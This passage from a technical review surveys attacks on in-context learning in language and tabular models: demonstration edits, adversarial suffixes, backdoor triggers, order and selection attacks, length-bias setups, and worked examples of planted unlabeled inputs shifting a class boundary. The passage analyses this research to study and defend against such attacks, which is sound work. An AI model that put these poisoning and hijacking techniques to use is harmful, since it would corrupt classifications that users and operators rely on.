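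| Knowledge of queries | The exact query; 15 samples for the transferable version | Two to four samples | Samples from the same task | Trigger must appear in the query or template |
| Goal | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
| Budget | Edits to every demonstration, similarity at least 0.8 | Short suffix on every demonstration | Up to three tokens in each demonstration | Trigger in four to six demonstrations |
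| Models | GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B | GPT2-XL, OPT, Vicuna, LLaMA, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT2-XL, OPT, Llama 2 and 3.2, Mistral 7B | OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, MPT, Falcon |
| Datasets | SST-2, RTE, TREC, DBpedia | SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes, AG News | SST-2, AG News, OLID (offensive posts) | SST-2, AG News, OLID |
| Demonstrations | 1, 4 or 8 | 2, 4 or 8 | 2 to 12 | About 10 to 12 |
| SST-2 example | LLaMA-7B, 8 demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 demonstrations | Llama 3.2 1B, 8 demonstrations | OPT-6.7B, about 12 demonstrations |
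| Clean accuracy | 92.2% | 97.4% on positive reviews, 81.0% on negative | 89.1% | 91.3% with the backdoor in place |
| Attack success rate | 56.4% | 100% of negative reviews | 48.3% | 99.8% |

ICLAttack and BAM-ICL were tested under different conditions, so the twofold gap between their results doesn't mean that ICLAttack is twice as strong. ICLAttack may alter the query and needs to cause only one kind of error, while BAM-ICL has access to only part of the context. The denominators of the reported rates also differ. The rate for advICL excludes queries that the model already got wrong, while the rate for the suffix attack, derived here from accuracy on negative reviews, includes them. Llama 3.1 8B misclassified 19% of those reviews without any attack, so the suffixes raised the error rate by 81 points.

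Even a single attack's success rate depends heavily on details of the prompt. With one demonstration from SST-2, advICL succeeded against LLaMA-7B on 41.9% of eligible queries under one template and on 81.0% under another. This gap is larger than many of the differences between attacks. The attacks' budgets are also not directly comparable, since there is no way to convert between a sentence similarity of 0.8, three changed tokens and an added sentence.

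Comparisons within one paper are safer because the model, data and template stay the same. But the main results compare attacked contexts with clean ones, not with contexts that contain equally large random edits. This hardly matters for attacks that drive accuracy to zero. But random suffixes might also cause a small effect, such as the fall from 91.9% to 87.8% on negative Rotten Tomatoes reviews that Zhou and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B with two demonstrations.

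### What attention and hidden states reveal

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes work by diverting attention. They compared LLaMA-7B's attention weights on a clean and an attacked SST-2 prompt as the model produced the label. In the attacked prompt, two suffix tokens received the largest weights. The explanation is plausible because more weight on the suffixes leaves less for the review.

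However, the evidence is a single prompt chosen as an illustration. Unusual tokens might attract attention whether or not they change the answer, and a large attention weight doesn't establish a large effect on the output. A stronger test would block attention from the label position to the suffixes and check whether the model then predicts the correct label. If random suffixes drew as much attention without changing the answer, that would count against the explanation.

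ICLPoison selects edits for their effect on hidden states, so finding altered states afterwards confirms only that the selection worked. If accuracy also falls, disturbing these states is one way to cause errors, but character edits and backdoor triggers may work differently. An experimenter could test this by restoring the clean hidden states during those attacks and measuring how much accuracy recovers.

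The most informative evidence on backdoors comes from moving the trigger sentence. ICLAttack succeeded against OPT-6.7B on 99.8% of queries when the trigger was at the end of each text, directly before the label, on 36.2% when it was at the start, and on 19.8% when its position was random. A model that had learned "this sentence means negative" as a general rule should be less sensitive to position.

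The pattern looks more like copying. A transformer can complete repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence and reproducing what followed it. The target label follows the trigger when the trigger ends the review, but the rest of the review follows it when the trigger comes first. Zhao and colleagues did not test this account directly, and a strong preference for recent text could also contribute. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the trigger at the end of each review and inserting a different neutral sentence between it and each label.

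### Whether more demonstrations weaken a prompt

In the advICL experiments, the attack succeeded more often with eight demonstrations than with one on every model and dataset. For LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, its success rate rose from 59.4% to 97.7%. The attacker could edit every demonstration, so the seven added demonstrations gave it more text to change. This may be why the extra data did not have the expected effect of making the classifiers more reliable.

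Adding demonstrations can make a classification harder to change for an attacker who edits only one of them, but easier for an attacker who edits them all. Suppose the correct label leads by 1.6 in log-probability with four clean demonstrations and by 2.0 with eight, and that each edited demonstration reduces the lead by 0.3, with the reductions adding up. An attacker who edits one demonstration leaves a lead of 1.3 with four demonstrations and 1.7 with eight. An attacker who edits all of them removes 1.2 with four, which is not enough to change the answer, and 2.4 with eight, which is.

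The distinction between a fixed number and a fixed proportion also mattered in Anwar and colleagues' small transformers. In the advICL experiments, the attacker always controlled all the demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who contributes one poisoned item to a large pool.

Part of the rise also comes from how the success rate is calculated. On SST-2, LLaMA-7B's accuracy under attack was nearly the same with one demonstration (40.0%) as with eight (40.2%). The success rate still rose from 41.9% to 56.4%, because clean accuracy rose from 69.0% to 92.2% and there were more correct answers that the attack could flip. On DBpedia, however, accuracy under attack did fall, from 28.8% to 1.8%.

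Results for other attacks are mixed. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that more demonstrations make hijacking easier, and most of their sentiment results agree. But on AG News, the suffix attack was less effective against LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations than with four. The model's average accuracy on the three topics other than the target was 28.5% with eight and 6.7% with four. In BAM-ICL, increasing the number of demonstrations from three to 12 quadrupled the number of tokens the attacker could change but raised the success rate against OPT-1.3B on SST-2 only from 47.3% to 52.7%.

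An experimenter could isolate the effect by attacking a fixed number of demonstrations and adding clean ones around them. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar setup as a defense, and the added clean demonstrations restored much of the lost accuracy in several models.

### Newer models

The success rates in this section all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The newest with published figures are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, both small. Chu and colleagues also took demonstrations they had altered to attack an OPT model and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They describe the success rate as similar but don't give a number.

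The closest thing to a replication on a newer model is a baseline from Zhou and colleagues, who adapted advICL's approach, using character swaps that imitate typing errors. With eight demonstrations from SST-2, accuracy averaged over the two classes fell by 33 points for LLaMA-7B but by less than 5 for Llama 3.1 8B. With four demonstrations, it fell by about 2 points for LLaMA-7B and about 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are too inconsistent to show that newer models resist such edits.

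Resistance to the greedy suffix search doesn't consistently increase with release date either. Llama 3.1 8B withstood it with eight demonstrations, but so did Vicuna-7B, a 2023 version of LLaMA with further training on chatbot conversations. The gradient search still reduced both models' accuracy on negative reviews to below 1%. Attacks on newer or further-trained models may therefore require better access to the model but still succeed when the attacker has it.

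These experiments did not test several conditions common in 2026. The attacked models gave a label immediately, whereas many current models reason at length first, which might reveal that a suffix is irrelevant or give it more chances to mislead the model. The prompts held at most about 12 demonstrations, though current models accept hundreds. A realistic attacker who contributes to a retrieval pool would control only one or two of the demonstrations in a prompt, would not know the query, and might not have access to the model's gradients. The published success rates don't measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

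## Experiments that only choose and order correct examples

An attacker who curates the pool of demonstrations or runs the retrieval software can steer a classifier just by choosing and ordering genuine, correctly labeled examples. This is the hardest kind of attack to detect, because no single example looks wrong and the records of where each text came from will be accurate.

A pool of 1,000 examples contains about $2 \times 10^{19}$ different sets of eight, and each set can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A reviewer can only check whether the context as a whole looks like a random draw, and to do that must know which property to examine.

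### The order of the examples

The best-known early result on example order is from *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2021). According to *Order Matters* (Li et al.), the best orders brought accuracy close to the state of the art at the time, while poor ones reduced it to near chance on tasks such as SST-2 and AG News.

In their own, more recent experiments, order had a much smaller effect. The standard deviation of accuracy across random orders ranged from 1.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano it was 2.3 points, slightly more than the 2.0 points from changing the examples. The classification prompts held between 8 and 28 demonstrations, while the large swings reported for GPT-3 in 2021 came from prompts with four. Both newer models and longer prompts may therefore have contributed to the smaller effect.

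These figures describe ordinary variation among random orders, but an attacker would search for a bad one. If accuracy across contexts follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the worst of $n$ random contexts has an expected accuracy of

$$\mu - c_n \sigma$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.5 for ten contexts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. With a standard deviation of two points, searching a hundred orders would lower accuracy by about five points. An honest curator would get an order that bad about once in a hundred prompts, while the attacker could use it every time. Part of the five points would be luck on the queries used for the search, and would disappear on new ones.

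Li and colleagues ran such a search for good orders instead of bad ones. They scored up to 128 orders on labeled sample queries and tested the best one on new queries. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight. This figure overstates the benefit of searching, because with an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of two points, an average order would already reach about 94% of the best order's accuracy. The selected orders kept much of their advantage on new queries from the same dataset but lost it between two mathematics datasets. An attacker would probably also need sample queries similar to the victim's.

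Adding demonstrations may not make classifiers less sensitive to their order when the task requires reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that, with demonstrations that included worked reasoning, accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more across five random orders as the number of demonstrations grew.

### Correct examples of the wrong kind

Changing the examples can lower accuracy far more than reordering them. Qiu and colleagues edited film-review sentences from SST-2 to reverse their sentiment, and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" at the start of a positive sentence and relabeled the sentence negative. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations and an instruction to classify sentiment, and they left the queries unedited. As a control, they replaced demonstrations with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sun rising in the east. The table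 gives average accuracy over 100 random runs, in percent, for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | No edits | Half edited | Three quarters edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
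| Gemma 4 2B | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

An attacker would need to control most of the context to cause a large loss. No model lost more than 1.5 points when a quarter of the demonstrations were edited, and only Llama 2 7B lost more than three points when half were. The largest models in the newer families lost less than a point even when every demonstration was edited.

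The control separates the effect of misleading examples from that of useless ones. Llama 2 7B lost 14 points with neutral facts, so about a third of its 43-point loss could come from having no useful reviews in the prompt. Most of the other models lost little or nothing with neutral facts.

Similarity probably explains much of the rest. The original and edited sentences had opposite labels but shared 87% of their distinct tokens on average, so a model that relies on similarity would match a clean, positive query to a negative demonstration. The linear transformer had the same weakness when a correct demonstration was just across the boundary from the query. In a further test, edits that changed the wording more did less harm when they made up a small share of the context.

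Qiu and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that demonstrations also indicate what kind of input will follow. Results on edited queries partly support this. Llama 2 7B classified 93.6% of edited queries correctly with no demonstrations, 48.0% with 32 clean demonstrations and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. But a mismatch between demonstrations and queries can't explain the losses for Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B. Switching from clean to edited demonstrations lowered their accuracy on edited queries too, from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma and from 39.2% to 15.8% for Qwen.

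The most damaging position for the edited examples depended on the model. With 28 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B had 58.1% accuracy when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when they were placed randomly. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when they came first (85.2%) than when they came last (92.8%). Small differences in these results are unreliable, because Llama 2 7B's accuracy with 24 randomly placed edits was 80.3% in the main experiment and 88.2% in this one.

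In the stricter test on logic questions, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but left the demonstrations' answers unchanged. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5 27B.

Qiu and colleagues wrote new sentences for these experiments, so a curator choosing from an existing pool may not find enough like them to get the same effect. A prompt full of negated statements might also look strange to a reviewer. But they drew the examples at random, so a search for the most damaging ones could do more harm. With every demonstration edited, Llama 2 70B averaged 87.6% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. By the formula for the worst of a hundred, a search could lower that to about 58%.

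### A coincidence created by the selection

An attacker can also choose examples so that an irrelevant feature predicts the label. If all the positive reviews in a prompt are long and all the negative ones are short, the demonstrations fit a rule about length as well as one about sentiment. ICLAttack created the same ambiguity with its trigger sentence, but using length requires no added text, and every query already has a length. A spammer who knew that the model associated length with legitimate mail could write longer messages.

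Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this on seven two-class datasets and five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the eight longest training examples of one class and the eight shortest of the other as demonstrations, then repeated the experiment with the classes swapped. They sorted the test queries into six groups by length and compared accuracy across the groups. They also ran the test with randomly chosen demonstrations.

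The models did worse on queries whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations in their class. For Llama 3 8B, the effect generally began at about eight demonstrations and grew stronger with more, up to the 32 tested. On one dataset, it persisted when the average lengths of the two classes differed by only about three tokens. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the effect didn't vary consistently with model size.

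Schoch and Ji present the effect in charts, which makes it hard to compare with the success rates of other attacks. Their main results also come from two datasets designed to be difficult. A model that can barely do the task has little besides length to rely on, so length may matter less for easier inputs such as ordinary film reviews.

The length of the demonstrations could also override earlier training. Schoch and Ji first fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a length bias. Randomly chosen demonstrations then largely removed the models' bias, and demonstrations with the opposite length pattern reversed it.

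A reviewer who thought to check length could catch a crude version of this attack, in which all eight examples of one class are longer than all eight of the other. If length were unrelated to the label, only one prompt in 6,435 would show this split by chance. But the attacker could use punctuation, topic or vocabulary instead, and a reviewer who checked thousands of independent features would expect to find equally clean splits in honest prompts.

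### Genuine rows near the class boundary

Selecting examples had almost no effect in the closest comparison with other attacks. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on classifying network traffic as benign or malicious, using two datasets. Each context held 2,000 rows, half from each class, and each result is an average over five trials with 1,000 test rows.

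For the selection attack, Nassiri and colleagues gave each candidate row a score equal to its distance from the nearest row of the other class:

$$d_i = \min_{j:\, y_j \neq y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

They filled up to 20% of the context with the lowest-scoring rows, taking equal numbers from each class, and chose the rest at random. Each pair of figures in the table gives TabPFN-2.5 first and TabICL second.

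| Attack | What changes | Budget | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Values and labels of context rows; trigger in the query | 10 of 2,000 rows | Success rate 95.9%, 99.7% | Success rate 100%, 99.7% |
| Label flipping | Labels of malicious rows | 20% | Accuracy 98.9%, 88.2% | Accuracy 99.6%, 86.9% |
| Selection | Which genuine rows appear | 20% | Accuracy 99.6%, 99.7%; 99.8% for both without selection | Accuracy 99.9% for both; 99.9%, 100.0% without selection |
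| Altered query | Values in the query | Up to 0.5 standard deviations per column | At most 38 and 35 points above random noise | At most 54 and 51 points above random noise |

The backdoor's success doesn't show what correct examples can do, because its context rows had false labels. Its main trigger also set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check should catch.

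Nassiri and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a conventional tree-based method. The backdoor attack's success rate against it was zero, but only because they trained it on clean rows. In the selection experiment, they trained it on the selected rows, and its accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, made a fairer comparison by fitting conventional methods, including XGBoost and a small neural network, to the same poisoned contexts. They tested the tabular models TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 24 datasets, where clean accuracy was about 88%. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

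| Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Inject labels near the class boundary | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Inject labels at class centers | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Replace values by their rank within each column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

Flipping central labels and replacing values by ranks hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 substantially more than they hurt the neural network. The two kinds of injection hurt the network at least as much as they hurt the tabular models, so those losses don't point to a weakness specific to in-context learning. None of these attacks is limited to choosing genuine rows.

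### Why crowding the boundary did no harm

The lack of an effect in the selection experiment could mean that the models are robust, that the selection strategy was weak, or that the budget was too small.

Learning theory predicts some robustness in this setting. At least 1,600 of the 2,000 rows were still a random sample, and adding correct examples to a random sample can't much raise the overall error of a learner that fits all the examples. Accuracy near 100% suggests that these models came close to fitting the data. XGBoost was equally unaffected, so in-context learning may have no special protection. The tabular models are also not robust in general, since ten rows with a trigger and false labels were enough to control their predictions.

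The strategy was weak, and may even have helped the models. A helpful teacher would also choose rows on both sides of a boundary, because they show where it lies. Biloš and colleagues found that TabICLv2 behaves roughly as if it averaged the context rows of each class and assigned the query to the class with the nearer average. If those averages are 0.25 and 0.75 on a line, the boundary is at 0.5. Replacing 20% of each class with rows at 0.49 and 0.51 moves the averages to about 0.30 and 0.70, and the boundary stays at 0.5. Replacing the same share with negatives at 0.49 and positives at 0.99 would move the boundary to about 0.55. Nassiri and colleagues ruled out such uneven choices by taking equal numbers of rows near the boundary from both classes.

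The score may also have picked the wrong rows. Nassiri and colleagues computed distances before putting the columns on a common scale, although the models received scaled values. If one column records durations up to a million microseconds and another is either 0 or 1, a tiny difference in duration outweighs any difference in the second column. On N-BaIoT, the test rows that the score ranked as hardest weren't hard, since the models classified at least 99.4% of them correctly.

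The share of demonstrations an attacker can change also matters. Qiu and colleagues found little harm when a quarter were edited and much more when all were. The 20% limit excludes an attacker who controls the retrieval software and could choose the entire context. That attacker could also fill the prompt with correct examples of a single class, as in the contexts that reduced both of Liu's models to 0% on queries from the other class.

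The weak strategy and the easy data are therefore more likely explanations than unusually robust models. Nassiri and colleagues also warn against generalizing from this one strategy. A stronger experiment would use harder data, let the attacker choose every row, and search for selections that cause errors on sample queries. It would then compare, on new queries, the worst selection with the worst of an equal number of random contexts.

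## How unlabeled inputs move a classifier: theory and small trained models

An attacker who can only add unlabeled texts has fewer ways to influence a classifier than one who controls demonstrations, since empirical risk minimization does not use unlabeled texts. *Semi-supervised learning* methods, however, combine a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, and transformers can do the same within a prompt.

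### What unlabeled inputs reveal

Unlabeled inputs show where the classes lie if inputs of the same class tend to form a cluster. Suppose a learner has one negative example at −1 and one positive example at +1. It represents each class by its mean and puts the boundary midway, at 0. It then receives 16 unlabeled inputs, eight at −1 and eight at 2.

*Expectation-maximization* (EM) estimates a label for each unlabeled input from the current means, re-estimates the means using those labels, and repeats until the means stop changing. In a simple version that gives each input one definite label, the eight inputs at 2 join the positive class and raise its mean to 17/9, or about 1.89. The boundary moves to 0.44, close to the midpoint between the two clusters.

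This helps only if the clusters match the labels. Film reviews might cluster by genre instead of sentiment, and a learner that followed those clusters would separate horror reviews from comedy reviews. Synthetic experiments are usually designed so that clusters and labels match. For example, *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) shifts every input slightly toward its own class before removing most of the labels. The paper predicts that unlabeled inputs from the same clusters will then make attention indicate a query's class more reliably.

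### Why a linear transformer needs more than one layer

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, study two clusters centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Each prompt has a new random direction $\mu$ of length 1, and each input is

$$x_i = y_i^*\,\mu + \xi_i$$

where $y_i^*$ is the true label, +1 or −1, and $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The prompt gives only some of the labels and puts 0 in place of the rest.

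Li and colleagues prove that the best one-layer linear transformer sums the terms $y_i \langle x_i, x_q \rangle$, as it would if every example had a label. An unlabeled input has $y_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum. This rule is the best available for labeled data alone, but with ten labeled examples, adding about 10,000 unlabeled inputs to the prompt did not change its accuracy.

With a second layer, the first can fill in the missing labels. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and $y$ the list of labels, including the zeros. Each layer can perform the update

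$$y \leftarrow y + c\,X X^\top y$$

where $c$ is a constant fixed in training. An unlabeled input's entry starts at 0 and becomes positive if the input resembles the positive examples, or negative if it resembles the negative ones. The next layer uses these guesses as if they were labels. The process resembles EM, though Li and colleagues point out that it is not exactly equivalent. After one update, the prediction for a query $x_q$ is the sign of

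$$x_q^\top (I + c\,X^\top X)\,X^\top y$$

Additional layers can produce higher powers of $X^\top X$, up to the third with two layers and the 120th with five. High powers isolate the direction in which the inputs vary most. With enough unlabeled inputs, this direction lies along the line through the two cluster centers.

If the number of unlabeled inputs is unlimited and $m$ inputs have labels, a linear transformer with at least two layers can reach an error rate of

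$$Q(1/\sigma) + Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma) - 2\,Q(1/\sigma)\,Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the error that remains because the clusters overlap. $Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$ is the probability that the labeled examples attach the two labels to the wrong clusters. With $\sigma = 1$, the error is 26.7% with one label and 15.9% with ten, which is almost the minimum. In ten dimensions, ten labels without any unlabeled inputs would leave an error of roughly 24%.

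The unlabeled inputs therefore determine the line joining the clusters, and the labels determine only which end is positive. An attacker who controls most of the unlabeled inputs could influence the boundary's direction more than one who contributes a few demonstrations.

The guarantee for a finite number of inputs requires at least $8d\sigma^2$ labels. That is 80 for the ten-dimensional experiments, some of which used only ten labels. Li and colleagues also report the best of ten training runs for each setting, so a typical run may do worse. The proofs cover only linear attention. In the experiments, softmax attention alone did no better than linear attention, but complete transformers did better than both.

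Li and colleagues then applied the idea to the tabular model TabPFN-v2. They gave it ten labeled and ten unlabeled rows, had it guess the missing labels, and put the guesses back into the context as soft labels. After five rounds, average accuracy over 17 datasets rose from 68.8% to 73.2%. Part of the gain may come from choosing the larger class more often. On the four datasets with the largest gains, always choosing the larger class would have scored higher than the model did after five rounds. The procedure also keeps the round with the most confident guesses, without checking whether they are correct.

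### Expectation-maximization through chain of thought

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, run the same layers repeatedly instead of adding more. Their transformer uses *chain of thought*, generating intermediate results and taking them as input before it answers. These results are vectors that estimate the class means rather than sentences.

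Their data model allows any number of classes, each a round cluster with the same spread. The prompt contains $N$ labeled and $M$ unlabeled inputs. Liu and Yang construct a four-layer transformer that first sets each class mean from the labeled examples. At every later step, it estimates the probability $p_{ij}$ that unlabeled input $j$ belongs to class $i$, then updates the mean $\mu_i$ of that class:

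$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_j p_{ij}\,(\mu_i - x_j)$$

The sum covers only the unlabeled inputs, so labels determine where the means start but have no direct effect afterwards. The step size $\eta$ shrinks over time. After the last step, the transformer assigns each unlabeled input to the class with the nearest mean.

Liu and Yang prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated means is at most proportional to

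$$\frac{1}{N + \sqrt[4]{M}}$$

provided that there are enough inputs of both kinds and enough steps. In this bound, 10,000 unlabeled inputs are worth only ten labeled ones. The actual benefit could be larger, since this is an upper limit on the error. The proof also needs enough labeled examples to start the means close to their true values.

A second theorem shows that if the training data include the intermediate steps of a reference EM algorithm, gradient descent quickly brings the first layer to the required weights. Liu and Yang set the other three layers by hand. Their experiments used the same architecture with three classes in three dimensions, five labeled examples and up to 20 unlabeled inputs. Accuracy rose with the number of unlabeled inputs and exceeded that of the best possible classifier that uses only the labeled examples. These results show that a transformer can learn EM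 when trained on EM's intermediate steps, but not that a language model would discover it in ordinary training.

### When classes are not compact clusters

Class means are a poor summary if a class is spread along a curved surface. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) places 100 points on a surface such as a cylinder or a rolled-up sheet and labels them by their distance along the surface from a chosen center. Two points on neighboring turns of the roll can be close in space but far apart on the sheet. Unlabeled points help because they fill in the surface between the labeled ones.

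Their transformer has two stages. The first compares all the inputs and builds a *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that records which inputs are close neighbors. From this matrix it computes new coordinates that change gradually from neighbor to neighbor. The second stage fits the labels to these coordinates by gradient descent. Fan and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for each stage, but they don't prove how accurate the resulting classifier will be.

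On cylinders, the trained model reached about 90% accuracy once a quarter of the points had labels, 5 to 7 percentage points above the strongest alternative. That alternative also used the unlabeled points, through coordinates that Fan and colleagues computed separately, so the gap measures the benefit of training both stages together, not of using unlabeled data. A classifier that used only the original coordinates of the labeled points did much worse.

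Fan and colleagues also trained the model only on simple surfaces and tested it on sequences of 100 generated images. It classified about 77% correctly with 15 labels and more than 62% with three.

An ordinary transformer without the two-stage design classified photographs poorly until it had trained on roughly 1,200 classification tasks. Its accuracy then rose sharply, just as its representations began to separate the classes. This suggests that ordinary transformers can also learn to use unlabeled context, but the evidence that they do so in the same way is modest. After 5,000 tasks, only about 27% of an input's nearest neighbors in the ordinary transformer's representation were also its nearest neighbors in the Laplacian coordinates.

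### Planting unlabeled inputs

The proofs and experiments above all assume that the unlabeled inputs come from the same classes as the query and that no attacker chose them. The attacks below are therefore inferences from the mechanisms.

Take the learner with labeled points at −1 and +1 again, and suppose an attacker adds eight unlabeled inputs at 0.4. They are closer to +1 than to −1, so the learner assigns them to the positive class, whose mean falls to

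$$\frac{1 + 8 \times 0.4}{9} = \frac{4.2}{9} \approx 0.467$$

The boundary moves from 0 to −0.267, so a query at −0.2 is now classified as positive instead of negative, although the attacker hasn't changed any labels. Another round of EM produces the same guesses, so the boundary stays there.

If the numbers measured how favorable a film review is, the attacker would have made the learner classify a slightly unfavorable review as positive by adding mildly favorable ones. Each added review could be genuine, and the learner would guess its label correctly.

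| Unlabeled inputs in the context | Positive mean | Boundary | Query at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | Negative |
| Two planted at 0.4 | 0.600 | −0.200 | On the boundary |
| Eight planted at 0.4 | 0.467 | −0.267 | Positive |
| One planted at 0.05 | 0.525 | −0.238 | Positive |
| Eight planted at 0.4, plus eight honest inputs at −1 and eight at +1 | 0.718 | −0.141 | Negative |

A single planted input near the boundary can flip the query, but honest inputs dilute its effect. To flip this query with inputs at 0.4, the attacker needs more than two of them for each honest positive input at +1. Honest labeled examples would offer less protection in Liu and Yang's procedure, because they affect only the starting means. If all the unlabeled inputs were at 0.4 and the guesses were definite, the positive mean would keep moving toward 0.4 and the boundary toward −0.3, no matter how many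 labeled positives were at +1.

The direction of the effect depends on how definite the guesses are. EM normally splits an uncertain input between the classes in proportion to their probabilities. If the learner assumes a spread of 0.3 within each class, the eight planted inputs still move the boundary to about −0.27. With an assumed spread of 0.5, they also gradually pull the negative mean upward, and the boundary settles near +0.31. The query at −0.2 stays negative, while one at 0.2 changes from positive to negative. An attacker who misjudged the assumed spread could push the boundary the wrong way.

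The attack on the number line wouldn't work on the linear transformers that Li and colleagues analyze, because their boundary always passes through the origin, but planted inputs can still rotate that boundary. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the constant $c$ in the two-layer formula is 1. The query (1, −2) then scores +6 and is classified as positive. Each unlabeled input at (1, 1) lowers that score by 2, so four of them bring it to −2 and change the predicted label to negative.

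A single input at (2, 2) would have the same effect as those four, because an input's influence grows with the square of its length. An input at (−1, −1) would have the same effect as one at (1, 1), because it lies on the same line through the origin, at the same distance. In a one-layer model, none of these inputs would change the score.

### Poisoned unlabeled data in trained image classifiers

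Attacks on unlabeled data have worked against conventional neural networks. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) attacked image classifiers that predict labels for unlabeled images during training and then train on those predictions. To make the classifier mislabel a chosen target image, the attacker picks a labeled image of the desired class and adds a series of unlabeled blends that change gradually from that image to the target. The classifier learns the labeled image and gives the same label to the nearest blend. The label then spreads along the series until it reaches the target.

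The attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate training method tested, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It used only 0.1% of the unlabeled data, or about 50 images. Across three methods and three datasets, the success rate was 67% at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. Eight attempts per setting give only rough estimates. In a larger test with 1,600 shorter training runs, 51% of the attacks succeeded. The attack did not reduce overall accuracy in the main experiments.

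More accurate training methods were more vulnerable, perhaps because they extract more information from unlabeled data. If the same holds for in-context classification, models that use unlabeled inputs well will also be easier to mislead with them. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against one method, MixMatch, from five in eight to one in eight, but the rate against another, FixMatch, was still seven in eight.

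Spacing also mattered, because the label stopped spreading about 90% of the way to the target when the blends near it were too sparse. A transformer that passes labels between neighboring inputs, as Fan and colleagues' design does, might be vulnerable to a similar series of blends. One that relies on class means would be easier to attack by moving the means.

Carlini's attack takes place during training. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a model already in use, which makes it a closer precedent for in-context learning. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts an image classifier to each new batch of unlabeled images before it labels them. Many versions rescale each of the network's internal features using that feature's average and spread over the batch. If a feature averages 0 over 190 benign images, adding ten malicious images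 with a value of 40 raises the average to 2. An unaltered benign image with a value of 1 is then below average instead of above it.

Wu and colleagues optimized malicious images to make one honest image receive a chosen label. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added distortions, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods. On a distorted version of CIFAR-10, ten succeeded 23% to 26% of the time, and the attack needed 40 to succeed more than 80% of the time. In another version of the attack, meant to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on honest ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79% for the simplest adaptation method.

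These experiments confirm that unlabeled inputs from one user can change the labels of another user's inputs. But the attack relies mostly on batch averages. A standard transformer rescales each token's vector separately, so planted texts would have to act through attention instead. The attacker also knew the model's weights and could see every honest user's image in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) sets out a more realistic threat model, in which the attacker builds malicious images from a set that doesn't overlap with the honest users' images.

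## Unlabeled inputs in language models: what has been observed

Small transformers trained on synthetic clusters can use unlabeled inputs to place a class boundary. To test whether an attacker could exploit the same ability in a pretrained language model, an experimenter would add adversarially chosen texts to the context and measure how the classification of a separate query changes. The texts would carry no labels, commands or claims about the query. Published experiments meet some of these conditions, but none seems to meet them all.

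### Problems without solutions

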